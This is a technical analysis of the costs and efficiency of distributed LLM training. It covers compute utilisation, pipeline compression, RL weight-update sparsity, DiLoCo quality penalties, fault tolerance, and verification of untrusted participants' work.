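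Covenant-72B's low MFU probably has little to do with the internet, because each node held a full replica of the model and computed alone for 20 minutes at a time. Beam, which trained in a single cluster, reached only 18% on similar chips. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives an MFU of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 of the older H100s in a cluster. INTELLECT-1, also on H100s, was just as efficient while computing, and its MFU of 36.0% with synchronization is only slightly below Meta's range. So a node with eight good chips can compute about as efficiently as a large cluster, and it loses only the time it spends waiting for the connection.

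Orion-100B differs because its machines also depended on the internet while computing. Cruz estimates that during the training phase it ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach with fast links between them. Counting synchronization time, that falls to a little over half. The underlying figures are not very precise, since the reported 9,000 tokens per second would imply an MFU of 36%, not 30.8%. With either MFU, the computing share of 81.8% leaves out a substantial loss caused by how the run divided up the model.

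### Splitting the model's layers across nodes

In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every node had to hold the whole model, which rules out most machines. At 16 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 GB, while an A100 like those used in Orion-100B has 80 GB of memory and a good gaming card has 24 or 32 GB. Training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, because the chips also store gradients, intermediate results and running averages for each parameter.

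Splitting the model by layers, known as pipeline parallelism, avoids this problem. The first machine runs the text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next. The last machine compares the prediction with the actual text. Gradients then travel back through the machines, and each one calculates how to change its own parameters. Several batches are in the pipeline at any time, so a machine can work on one while another is in transit.

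Orion-100B had 16 such stages, with one A100 per stage, and three replicas of the whole pipeline. Its 48 chips were spread over five data centres in the United States. Without compression, each transfer between two stages was 140.6 megabytes, which takes 1.3 seconds at the median upload speed of 856 megabits per second. A batch crosses 15 boundaries forwards and 15 backwards, so its transfers would take about 40 seconds in total. Macrocosmos compressed the activations by a factor of 64, to 2.2 megabytes, which reduced the total to about 0.6 seconds. On a home connection, one compressed transfer would take 0.3 seconds instead of 19.

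Activations are harder to compress than updates. DiLoCo sends an update only once in many steps, and error feedback can make up for omissions in a later round. The next stage needs the activations immediately, so anything left out is permanently missing from that calculation. *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Orion's system. It estimates that matching a data centre's transfer times requires compressing activations by a factor of 100 to 300. The researchers found that simply passing the activations through a narrow layer slowed learning considerably, which they attributed to the loss of residual connections. These connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and help gradients reach the early layers. The researchers' modified layer compresses the activations but keeps part of this direct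 path open.

Splitting the model also makes synchronization easier. Each machine exchanges updates only with those that hold the same layers in other replicas, and all the stages can do this at once. In Orion-100B, each machine uploaded about a sixteenth of the model. Even so, synchronization took 22 minutes, partly because Cruz and his colleagues did not compress the updates and partly because a few machines with slow connections held up the rest.

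Pipelines become more efficient as the model's layers get wider. A layer's width is the number of values it passes on for each token. Doubling the width doubles the size of the activations but quadruples the layer's weights and arithmetic, so each byte sent comes with twice as much computation. Epoch AI cites this relationship, known as the square-cube law, as a reason pipelines become more practical over slow connections as models grow.

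For example, a standard layer with a width of 4,096 has about 200 million parameters and needs about 1.2 billion FLOP per token in training. At 16 bits per value, it sends about 16 kilobytes per token, forwards and backwards combined. A layer twice as wide needs 4.8 billion FLOP but sends only 32 kilobytes. A machine that holds several layers does even more computation per byte sent, since it sends activations only after the last of them. This puts small graphics cards at a disadvantage because they can hold only a few wide layers, and so do less computation per transfer than cards with more memory. Slow chips partly offset this because they give the connection more time to finish each transfer. As with the computing share, that reduces the waiting but does not make the computation cheaper.

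### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

The examples so far come from pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Companies then improve their models with reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Only the training step requires gradients. The machines that generate the answers need a recent copy of the model, but they don't have to communicate with each other.

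*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that took advantage of this. The run further trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster did the training, while volunteers' machines around the world generated the answers. For each round, these machines supplied 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and relay servers distributed the new version of the model. Other trusted machines checked a sample of the answers, since anyone could contribute.

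Distributing the 62-gigabyte model took 14 minutes on average, which would have been a heavy loss if the system had stopped to wait for each new version. Instead, the volunteers' machines kept writing answers with an older version, at least two rounds behind, while the training cluster worked on answers that had already arrived. In the run with shorter answers, a full batch of checked answers was ready 22 minutes after a new version had gone out, and the cluster needed about 22 minutes for its own part of the round. In the run with longer answers, these times were 29 and 21 minutes. The team reports that the training chips were idle for very little of either run.

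The answers are slightly out of date by the time the model learns from them. Before the main run, the team tested the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that delays of up to four rounds made no visible difference to its progress.

INTELLECT-2 used on average 4.5 times as much computation for generating answers as for training, although its report's discussion rounds this to 4. At least 80% of the computation could therefore run on machines with ordinary internet connections. The share of chip-hours was probably even higher because, as Epoch AI explains, a model writes its answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time reading the model from memory instead of calculating. The system also discarded problems for which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because the model can learn nothing from comparing equally good answers. These problems added to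 the computation for generation but not for training.

Prime Intellect nevertheless trained the successor in a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the run used 512 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, connected at 400 gigabits per second. The model has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. For reinforcement learning, the team assigned 16 eight-chip servers to training and 44 to generating answers, so generation still used almost three times as many chips as training.

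The report gives no reason for the choice of a single cluster, but the run's design suggests some. Before reinforcement learning, all 512 chips trained the model on example answers. This is ordinary training, which benefits from fast links. During reinforcement learning, the machines generating answers loaded each new version of the model as soon as it was ready, even in the middle of an answer, and then continued writing. Without these updates, a round took more than twice its usual 25 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, each version is about 212 gigabytes. At their earlier speed, the relay servers from INTELLECT-2 would have needed about 48 minutes to deliver one, which is almost two rounds. The cluster's network can transfer that much to a server in seconds.

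One result makes this obstacle much smaller. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) compared models before and after single steps of reinforcement learning. About 99% of the parameters were identical in the 16-bit format that the generating machines use. The training machines change nearly all of the parameters, but they store them in 32 bits, and most of the changes are so small that they disappear when rounded to 16 bits.

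A parameter stored in 16 bits changes only if the update is at least roughly 1/256 of its value, or about 0.00004 for a parameter of 0.01. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable if the steps are too large, so a typical step changes a parameter by only about 0.000003. These small changes add up in the 32-bit copy until they are large enough to change the 16-bit value.

The training machines therefore need to send only the values that have changed and their positions. In a live system over the public internet, this shrank the average update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, a factor of about 130. Unlike with SparseLoCo, no information is lost, and the receiving machines end up with exactly the same 16-bit model as if they had downloaded all of it. With a new version every 50 seconds, a connection of 0.2 gigabits per second can keep the chips busy 90% of the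 time, compared with 20 gigabits per second for full copies. Many home connections can download at 0.2 gigabits per second.

According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, Covenant AI, the company behind the method, said that 14-minute transfers like INTELLECT-2's make distributed reinforcement learning 10 to 20 times slower than the centralized kind. That would be true of a system that stopped for every transfer, but INTELLECT-2 did not. Smaller updates mainly help by letting the answers come from a more recent version of the model and by making larger models practical. If the method worked equally well for INTELLECT-3, it would cut each 212-gigabyte transfer to less than 2 gigabytes. It might not, because the experiments covered models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with the Adam optimizer, and INTELLECT-3 used Muon.

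Spreading out the training machines themselves is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky also combined their method with DiLoCo to train a 7-billion-parameter model across four groups of machines. The data each group sent per exchange fell from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77 gigabytes, and the model learned about as well as with DiLoCo alone. But they could use only 4 to 8 local steps between exchanges, because with more, the answers came from a version of the model too different from the ones in training. With so few steps, each group needs a connection of about 2.6 gigabits per second to stay busy 90% of the time. Data centres can get such connections, but few homes have them, so home computers are better suited to generating the answers than to training on them.

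## Extra computation needed for the same quality

Compression and long rounds keep the chips in a distributed run busy, but the chips' computation may still improve the model less than it would in a cluster. The quality ratio in the cost formula measures this shortfall. It is close to 1 for a run split over two to four sites, but it can fall far below 1 when dozens of nodes each train their own replica.

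### Why averaging replicas wastes work

The replicas in a DiLoCo run diverge because each trains on different text. After a few dozen steps, each replica is computing gradients for its own version of the model, so those gradients are less suited to improving the merged model. When two replicas move a parameter in opposite directions, averaging cancels the changes, even though the chips used computation to produce both. Some of this cancellation is useful because it removes noise from small samples of text.

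Drift grows with the length of the round. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports that eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.950 with 30 local steps per round, 2.976 with 120 and 3.008 with 240. Loss is the model's average prediction error on unseen text, so lower is better.

Adding replicas also raises the loss, even when the rounds stay short. Researchers usually hold the total batch of text per step constant, so each of 64 replicas processes 1/64 of it and gets noisier gradients. A cluster averages the gradients before applying the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. DiLoCo applies the optimizer to each replica's noisy gradients and then averages the resulting parameter changes. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order matters because common optimizers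 such as AdamW divide each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, which includes the noise.

Suppose two parameters both have a true gradient of 1. Over the full batch, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. A simplified AdamW divides by the square root of signal² + noise², which gives average steps of about 0.71 and 1.00. If the batch is split across 64 replicas, the noise in each replica is eight times as large, and the average steps shrink to 0.12 and 0.78. A higher learning rate would enlarge both steps, but the first parameter's step would still be 16% of the second's instead of 71%.

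To separate this effect from drift, Belilovsky and colleagues had the replicas of a 178-million-parameter model average their parameters after every step. With AdamW and 64 replicas, the loss was 3.157, compared with 2.880 in ordinary training and 3.208 when the replicas averaged every 30 steps. About five-sixths of the increase seen with 30-step averaging therefore appeared without drift, although the two tests also applied the averaged update differently. With this many replicas, a faster connection would recover little of the lost quality unless it were fast enough to average gradients instead of parameters.

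### How a small loss gap becomes a large compute bill

A 1% difference in loss sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with computation that closing the gap is expensive. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how slowly. They gave each model 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. For ordinary training, they found that loss falls as the number of parameters N to the power −0.0953. The rest follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

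training FLOP = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

loss ∝ N^−0.0953 ∝ FLOP^−0.048

extra compute factor = (distributed loss ÷ single-cluster loss)^21

The exponent of 21 is 1 divided by 0.048. A run whose loss is 1% higher therefore needs about 23% more computation to reach the same loss, a factor of 1.01^21, or 1.23. The quality ratio is the inverse of this factor, here 0.81. By the same formula, lengthening the rounds from 30 steps to 240 in the experiment above means that the run needs 1.5 times as much computation for the same quality. This constrains training over home connections, which need long rounds to keep the computing share up.

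The exponent is fairly stable across training methods. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 for three different optimizers, so closing a 1% gap in loss would take 22% more computation. No model can predict text perfectly, so formulas such as the one in *SNOO* (2025) include a constant floor below which loss cannot fall. Near that floor, closing a 1% gap takes more computation than a pure power law implies, so the factors below may be too low for very large models.

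### What the DiLoCo scaling experiments found

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They used one, two, four and eight replicas, with 30 local steps per round and the same number of tokens for both methods. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched extensively for the best learning rates and batch sizes. For the two largest models, they predicted these settings from the smaller ones and didn't test eight replicas.

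The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary training. The last column converts the eight-replica result into an extra compute factor.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Compute factor, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 90 million | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9 |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% | 1.6 |
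| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. With two replicas, it disappears at 2.4 billion parameters, and with four replicas, the largest models need only about 6% more computation. A company that links two or four of its own data centres can therefore treat the quality ratio as roughly 1.

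The penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow. The power law that Charles and colleagues fitted to the four-replica runs predicts that four-replica training would match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and be about 0.4% better at 10 billion. In the actual runs, it was 0.3% worse at both sizes. Imperfect settings could explain the difference, since nobody tuned the large runs directly.

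With one replica, DiLoCo has nothing to average and only adds its outer step, which applies momentum to the changes from the last 30 steps. In the one-replica column, this lowered the loss at every model size. A single cluster can use the outer step too, which affects what counts as well-run training there. The 2.4-billion-parameter model on eight replicas needs 1.35 times as much computation as one-replica DiLoCo, compared with 1.25 times as much as training without the outer step.

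Epoch AI uses the stricter comparison when it says that going from one node to eight is like cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. That figure matches the data for the 550-million-parameter model. The 2.4-billion-parameter model has a quality ratio of 0.74 by the stricter comparison and 0.80 against ordinary training, both better than the 0.67 in the break-even example. With 0.80, a distributed chip-hour in that example could cost up to 45% of a cluster chip-hour instead of 38%.

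### Does the penalty reach sixfold at 10,000 nodes?

Epoch AI also offers what it calls a naive extrapolation, which assumes that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the required computation by 1.5. Going from 1 node to 10,000 takes 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. The result depends heavily on the factor used. The 2.4-billion-parameter model's factor of 1.35 would give less than 4 at 10,000 nodes, while a formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their model sizes and replica counts would give almost 9.

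All these estimates rest on runs with at most eight replicas, and 10,000 is 1,250 times that number. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* has since covered up to 128 replicas, where earlier work had stopped at about 16 to 20, and Belilovsky and colleagues have tested up to 96.

The latter experiments allow a direct check of Epoch's rule because they include single-cluster runs at two model sizes. The 512-million-parameter model trained with 8.3 times as much computation as the 178-million-parameter one. On 64 replicas with AdamW, the larger model reached a loss of 2.881, almost the same as the 2.880 that the smaller model reached in a single cluster. Spreading the run over 64 replicas therefore took about eight times as much computation for the same loss, whereas Epoch's rule predicts only 2.25 times as much.

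Interpolating between the single-cluster runs gives compute factors for the other replica counts of the 512-million-parameter model:

| Replicas | Epoch's rule | DiLoCo with AdamW | Best optimizer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 2.4 | about 16 | 2.4 |

With AdamW, the rule holds at eight replicas, where it has data, but fails badly with more replicas. SOAP and SPlus, the best optimizers, do much better. They rotate the gradients into directions in which the noise is roughly independent, then even out the step sizes there. The last column compares these optimizers with the best single-cluster run, which used SOAP, because a well-run cluster would use the better optimizer. SPlus at 96 replicas is 2.1% worse than SPlus in a cluster, but 3.9% worse than SOAP in a cluster.

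Another remedy changes how the replicas' updates are merged. IsoLoCo, the method proposed in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, evens out the averaged update so that a few directions do not account for most of the change. With 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model, its loss was 9.7% above that of ordinary training, compared with 16.5% for standard DiLoCo. The 9.7% gap is still equivalent to needing about seven times the computation for the same quality.

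These tests used small models, and the increase in loss should be smaller for large ones. With SPlus and 64 replicas, loss was 3.1% higher than with the same optimizer in a cluster at 178 million parameters, but only 1.4% higher at 512 million. If the gap keeps shrinking as models grow, a 70-billion-parameter model could tolerate far more replicas than the table suggests. Nobody has run a controlled test anywhere near that size with dozens of replicas.

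The fixed total batch also exaggerates the problem for projects that can use larger batches. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified form of DiLoCo and finds that adding replicas increases noise when they share a fixed batch, but always helps when each keeps its own batch size. Real projects do let the batch grow, but only within limits. Each node in Covenant-72B processed about 390,000 tokens per step. With 10,000 such nodes, one round of 30 steps would use 118 billion tokens, and the run's entire 1.1 trillion tokens would last nine rounds instead of thousands. In the fit by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch grows only about 23-fold for 10,000 times as many replicas.

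A project with 10,000 machines can use fewer replicas if several machines share each one. With 16 machines per replica, as in Orion-100B, there are 625 replicas, and the factor under Epoch's rule falls from 6 to 3.5. But sharing a replica requires compressing the activations, which also lowers quality. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), compressing a 512-million-parameter model's activations to an eighth of their size raised the loss from 2.75 to 2.81, equivalent to needing about 1.6 times the computation. If the two penalties multiply, the total factor is about 5.5, only slightly below 6.

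The same paper argues that a run can make up for compression by training on more tokens, since it spends less time communicating. This can keep the run on schedule, but the extra tokens use more chip-hours and so raise its cost. The paper describes the effect of much heavier compression as "single-digit degradation", but a 5% higher loss already corresponds to needing 2.8 times the computation for the same quality.

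The sixfold figure is therefore a placeholder rather than a forecast. Standard DiLoCo on a small model exceeds it with 64 replicas, while a large model with a good optimizer might stay below it with many more. The largest runs so far have had too few replicas to test this. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14, and Covenant-72B merged the work of about 17 on average.

### Evidence that distributed runs lose little

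Some experiments suggest that training across sites need not reduce quality. In November 2026, the AI company Core Automation reported that a two-site run reached about 1% lower bits per byte than a single-site run with equal compute. Bits per byte is another measure of prediction error, so by the formula above, the single-site run would have needed roughly 23% more computation to match it. Charles and colleagues also found a gain with two replicas, but it was only 0.2%. Such a gain is an advantage of distribution only if a single cluster cannot get it by adding the same outer step.

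Other controlled comparisons still show a gap. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), ordinary training reached a validation loss of 2.723, DiLoCo 2.802 and AutoLoCo, which adapts the timing of its exchanges, 2.784. The formula converts these gaps into compute factors of about 1.8 for DiLoCo and 1.6 for AutoLoCo. In runs with two to eight sites, *FoMoE* (2026) found that LocalAdamW, a variant that also exchanges the optimizer's running averages, came closer to the single-site reference than DiLoCo while using a similar amount of communication.

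Only benchmark scores are available for the large public runs. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B and five other models on the same seven benchmarks, which mostly cover general knowledge and common sense. The table gives the average score and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Model | Where it trained | FLOP by the 6× rule | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
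| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| K2 | Cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| Consilience-40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0% | 24.2% |

Covenant-72B comes within two points of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B with 57% of the computation, and slightly beats K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, with 13% less computation. The three models did not use the same data, so these results are weaker evidence against a large quality penalty than they would otherwise be. Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B on more recent web text and finished with 14.2 billion tokens of selected material that included instructions, mathematics and code. They found that this last phase improved performance on the more complex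 tasks and slightly hurt it on some simpler ones.

The individual scores fit this explanation. Covenant-72B leads on MMLU but trails both cluster models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. They report that in small experiments on identical data, their method beat ordinary AdamW training on some of the same benchmarks. Those experiments are better evidence for the method, but their results may not hold at 72 billion parameters.

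Such comparisons can also mislead in the other direction, as Consilience-40B from the start-up Nous Research shows. It used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every benchmark, and its MMLU score was equivalent to random guessing. Its optimizer, DeMo, exchanges compressed updates after every step, so drift cannot be the reason. The tested version came from the first stage of a project that was still under way. The data, settings and compression could all have contributed to the low scores, but the scores do not show how much each one did.

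INTELLECT-1's capability looks more ordinary for the computation it used. Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used a similar amount of computation. Benchmarks like these can rule out a catastrophic loss of quality, but they can't separate a 1.3- or 1.5-fold difference in the computation needed from the effect of different data. For comparison, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* reports that replacing AdamW with the Muon optimizer is enough to reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.55.

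### When memory makes the model too small

A distributed run can also waste computation without drift if its nodes have too little memory for a model of the right size. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a higher-precision copy of the parameter and the optimizer's running averages. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes can therefore hold a full replica with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold one with about 40 billion. The actual limits are lower because intermediate results also take up memory.

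At 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for a given budget is:

parameters = √(training FLOP ÷ 120)

The 1.5-billion-parameter limit corresponds to a budget of 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The run that produced Pluralis-8B on home graphics cards used almost 100 times as much, enough for a model of about 15 billion parameters. Adding cards makes the mismatch worse, since it raises the budget without giving any card more memory. Pluralis therefore split its model over many machines, even though this requires more communication.

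The cost of an undersized model follows from a formula for loss that depends separately on parameters and tokens. For AdamW, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives:

loss = 21.43 × parameters^−0.1555 + 276.4 × tokens^−0.2804 + 1.73

The first term is the error due to limited model size, and more training text can't reduce it. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 24 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.90. A model half that size needs about 77 billion tokens to match it, which takes 1.6 times the computation and corresponds to a quality ratio of 0.62. A model a quarter of the size needs almost 6 times the computation. At about a ninth of the size, the first term is so large that no amount of text would bring the loss down to 2.90. The last two figures are only rough, because they apply the formula well beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters.

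This penalty adds to the one for averaging replicas. Charles and colleagues also trained models on 4 and 16 times the standard number of tokens, with up to four replicas. The loss curves for DiLoCo and ordinary training stayed roughly parallel, so training a small model for longer neither removes the averaging penalty nor makes it much worse.

A small model can still be the better choice because it takes less computation to use. Generating or reading a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. In the example above, training the half-size model to the same quality takes an extra 1.0 × 10^20 FLOP but saves 1.2 billion FLOP on every token it later processes, so it uses less computation overall after about 86 billion tokens. A popular chatbot would process that many quickly, but a research model that few people download might never do so.

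Many developers therefore choose small models even when memory is not a constraint. For example, *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 700 per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would have trained a model of about 12 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1 was also less than half the size that this rule gives for its computation, although its eight-chip nodes had enough memory for a larger model. If the buyer wants a small model anyway, distributed training should be compared with a cluster training the same model, and the memory limit then adds nothing to the cost of distribution.

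The limit is most restrictive for mixture-of-experts models, because a full replica must hold every parameter, including those a given token does not use. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs almost 11 terabytes of memory, the capacity of more than 130 H100s, even though processing each token uses only 37 billion parameters. Each site holding a full replica would therefore have to be a small data centre.

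## Unreliable and untrusted machines

Some of the computation in a distributed run never contributes to the model. A machine can fail or finish too late for its work to count, and an untrusted participant can upload an update without doing the training. The accepted share in the cost formula accounts for work that the project pays for but doesn't merge. Handling failures can be cheap, but guarding against dishonest participants can double or triple the cost.

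### Waiting for slow machines or leaving them out

Suppose ten nodes must each finish the same number of steps before they merge their updates. Nine take 20 minutes and one, the straggler, takes 30. If the project waits for the straggler, the other nine sit idle for 10 minutes each, and the nodes compute for only 70% of the paid time. If the project merges after 20 minutes without the straggler, it uses 90% of the work. Leaving the straggler out is cheaper here, but it moves the loss from the computing share to the accepted share.

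Most projects combine the two approaches. The IOTA system, by Quinque and colleagues, starts a merge once a set fraction of the nodes has finished a minimum number of batches. A node that is one batch short contributes nothing. Covenant-72B gave every node the same 20 minutes and kept spare nodes running to quickly replace any that dropped out.

Broken chips are a minor problem for runs of this size. At the failure rates seen in single clusters, twenty nodes with eight chips each should have a hardware failure about once every one to two weeks. Participants join and leave much more often. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the run, though each round had at most 20 places. At one point participation was so low that they had to extend the training schedule by 13,500 steps.

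### How Decoupled DiLoCo trains through failures

Hardware failures matter far more in runs with hundreds of thousands of chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo that Google researchers designed for runs of that size, in which no group of chips ever waits for another. The chips are divided into "learners", each of which holds a replica of the model and trains at its own pace. A "syncer", a program running on ordinary processors, divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments and merges the learners' versions of one fragment per training step while the learners keep training.

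The syncer needs reports from only a minimum number of learners, called a quorum. In most of the tests the quorum was one. If there is time left before the merged fragment is due, the syncer waits a little longer so that it can include more learners. The limit on this grace window depends on the spare time:

spare time = 2 × step time − time to reach the quorum − time to merge and send

If a step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 6 and merging takes 8, there are 6 seconds to spare, and the syncer spends part of that time waiting. It also gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens. A learner that returns after a long failure copies an up-to-date state from another learner.

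The grace window matters for model quality. In a test on two generations of Google's AI chips, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0% and kept useful work at 100%.

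The researchers studied failures by simulating clusters far larger than the ones they trained on. The table shows goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. An "elastic" system can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but all of its chips have to pause while it reorganizes.

| System | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
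|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Ordinary training, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 learners | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

A failure interrupts only one learner, so eight learners with 1.2 million chips do as well as a single elastic cluster with 150,000.

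Google's announcement of *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares goodput of 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for a system that isn't elastic. The fairer comparison is with the 58% for elastic training, and even that comes from a simulation in which each chip fails once a year on average, about six times the rate Meta measured when it trained Llama 3. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation, and goodput would be roughly 85% for elastic training and 97% for eight learners.

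Any loss of quality reduces this advantage. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with eight learners and failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text tasks and 58.6% on image tasks. Ordinary training without failures averaged 70.1% and 58.7%. These scores are too coarse to rule out the 1.25-fold increase in computation that Charles and colleagues measured for eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. With that penalty, Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% would be equivalent to 70%, which is still better than 58%. But at 150,000 chips, its 98% would be equivalent to only 78%, less than the 88% of elastic training. With four learners, which need only about 6% more computation, Decoupled DiLoCo would be slightly better than elastic training at that scale.

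### Ordinary clusters can tolerate failures too

A company can keep a failure from stopping the whole run without using DiLoCo. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this in a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings. With 100,000 chips, the cluster had a failure every 18 minutes and took up to 10 minutes to restart, which left 44% of the time for training. Spare chips on standby shortened the search for replacements, but reconnecting all the machines still took more than three minutes.

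Meta's new system restarts only the replica with the fault, while the others continue to exchange gradients at every step. The returning replica copies the current parameters from healthy machines while they compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the same averaged gradient as the others and is then up to date. The pause per failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, and the share of time spent training rose to 80%. Smaller tests on 256 chips showed no significant loss of quality.

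Fault tolerance is therefore a weak reason to spread a run across distant sites. The same team's earlier job on 32,000 chips lost only 3–5% of its time without the new system, and larger clusters can recover most of their lost time while still averaging gradients at every step.

### What it costs to check strangers' work

A company that trains on its own machines can assume that their operators are honest, but a network that pays strangers has to expect some of them to skip the training, copy someone else's update or try to damage the model. The simplest protection is to give the same work to several participants and compare their results. Two results are enough to detect a disagreement and three allow a majority vote, but the accepted share of the work falls to a half or a third, even if everyone is honest.

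Verde (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the start-up Gensyn, needs only two participants, as long as one of them is honest. Both run the whole task and save fingerprints of the model along the way. If their final results differ, a referee finds the first fingerprints that disagree. The participants then repeat that stretch with more frequent fingerprints until they have narrowed the dispute down to one training step, and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee only has to recompute that operation. With 20 fingerprints at each level, the participants repeat less than 6% of the training during the search.

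The bigger expense is getting two honest participants to produce identical results. Computers round after every addition, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums. Gensyn's software fixes the order, which prevents some of the calculations from running in parallel. On an A100, this lengthened training of a 1-billion-parameter model by 67%. Counting both participants, the work costs 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much as unchecked training. On the older T4 chip, the factor is 9.5. These tests used a single chip and 32-bit numbers, which chips process more slowly than the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the full slowdown compared with ordinary training was larger. A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second participant, but Arun and colleagues estimate that it costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself.

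Checking samples costs less but catches less. If a participant falsifies *k* of *N* steps and an auditor checks *s* steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the example of checking 10 out of 200 steps. The auditor has a 5% chance of catching one false step and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. To reach 90%, the auditor would have to check 180 steps in the first case and about 41 in the second.

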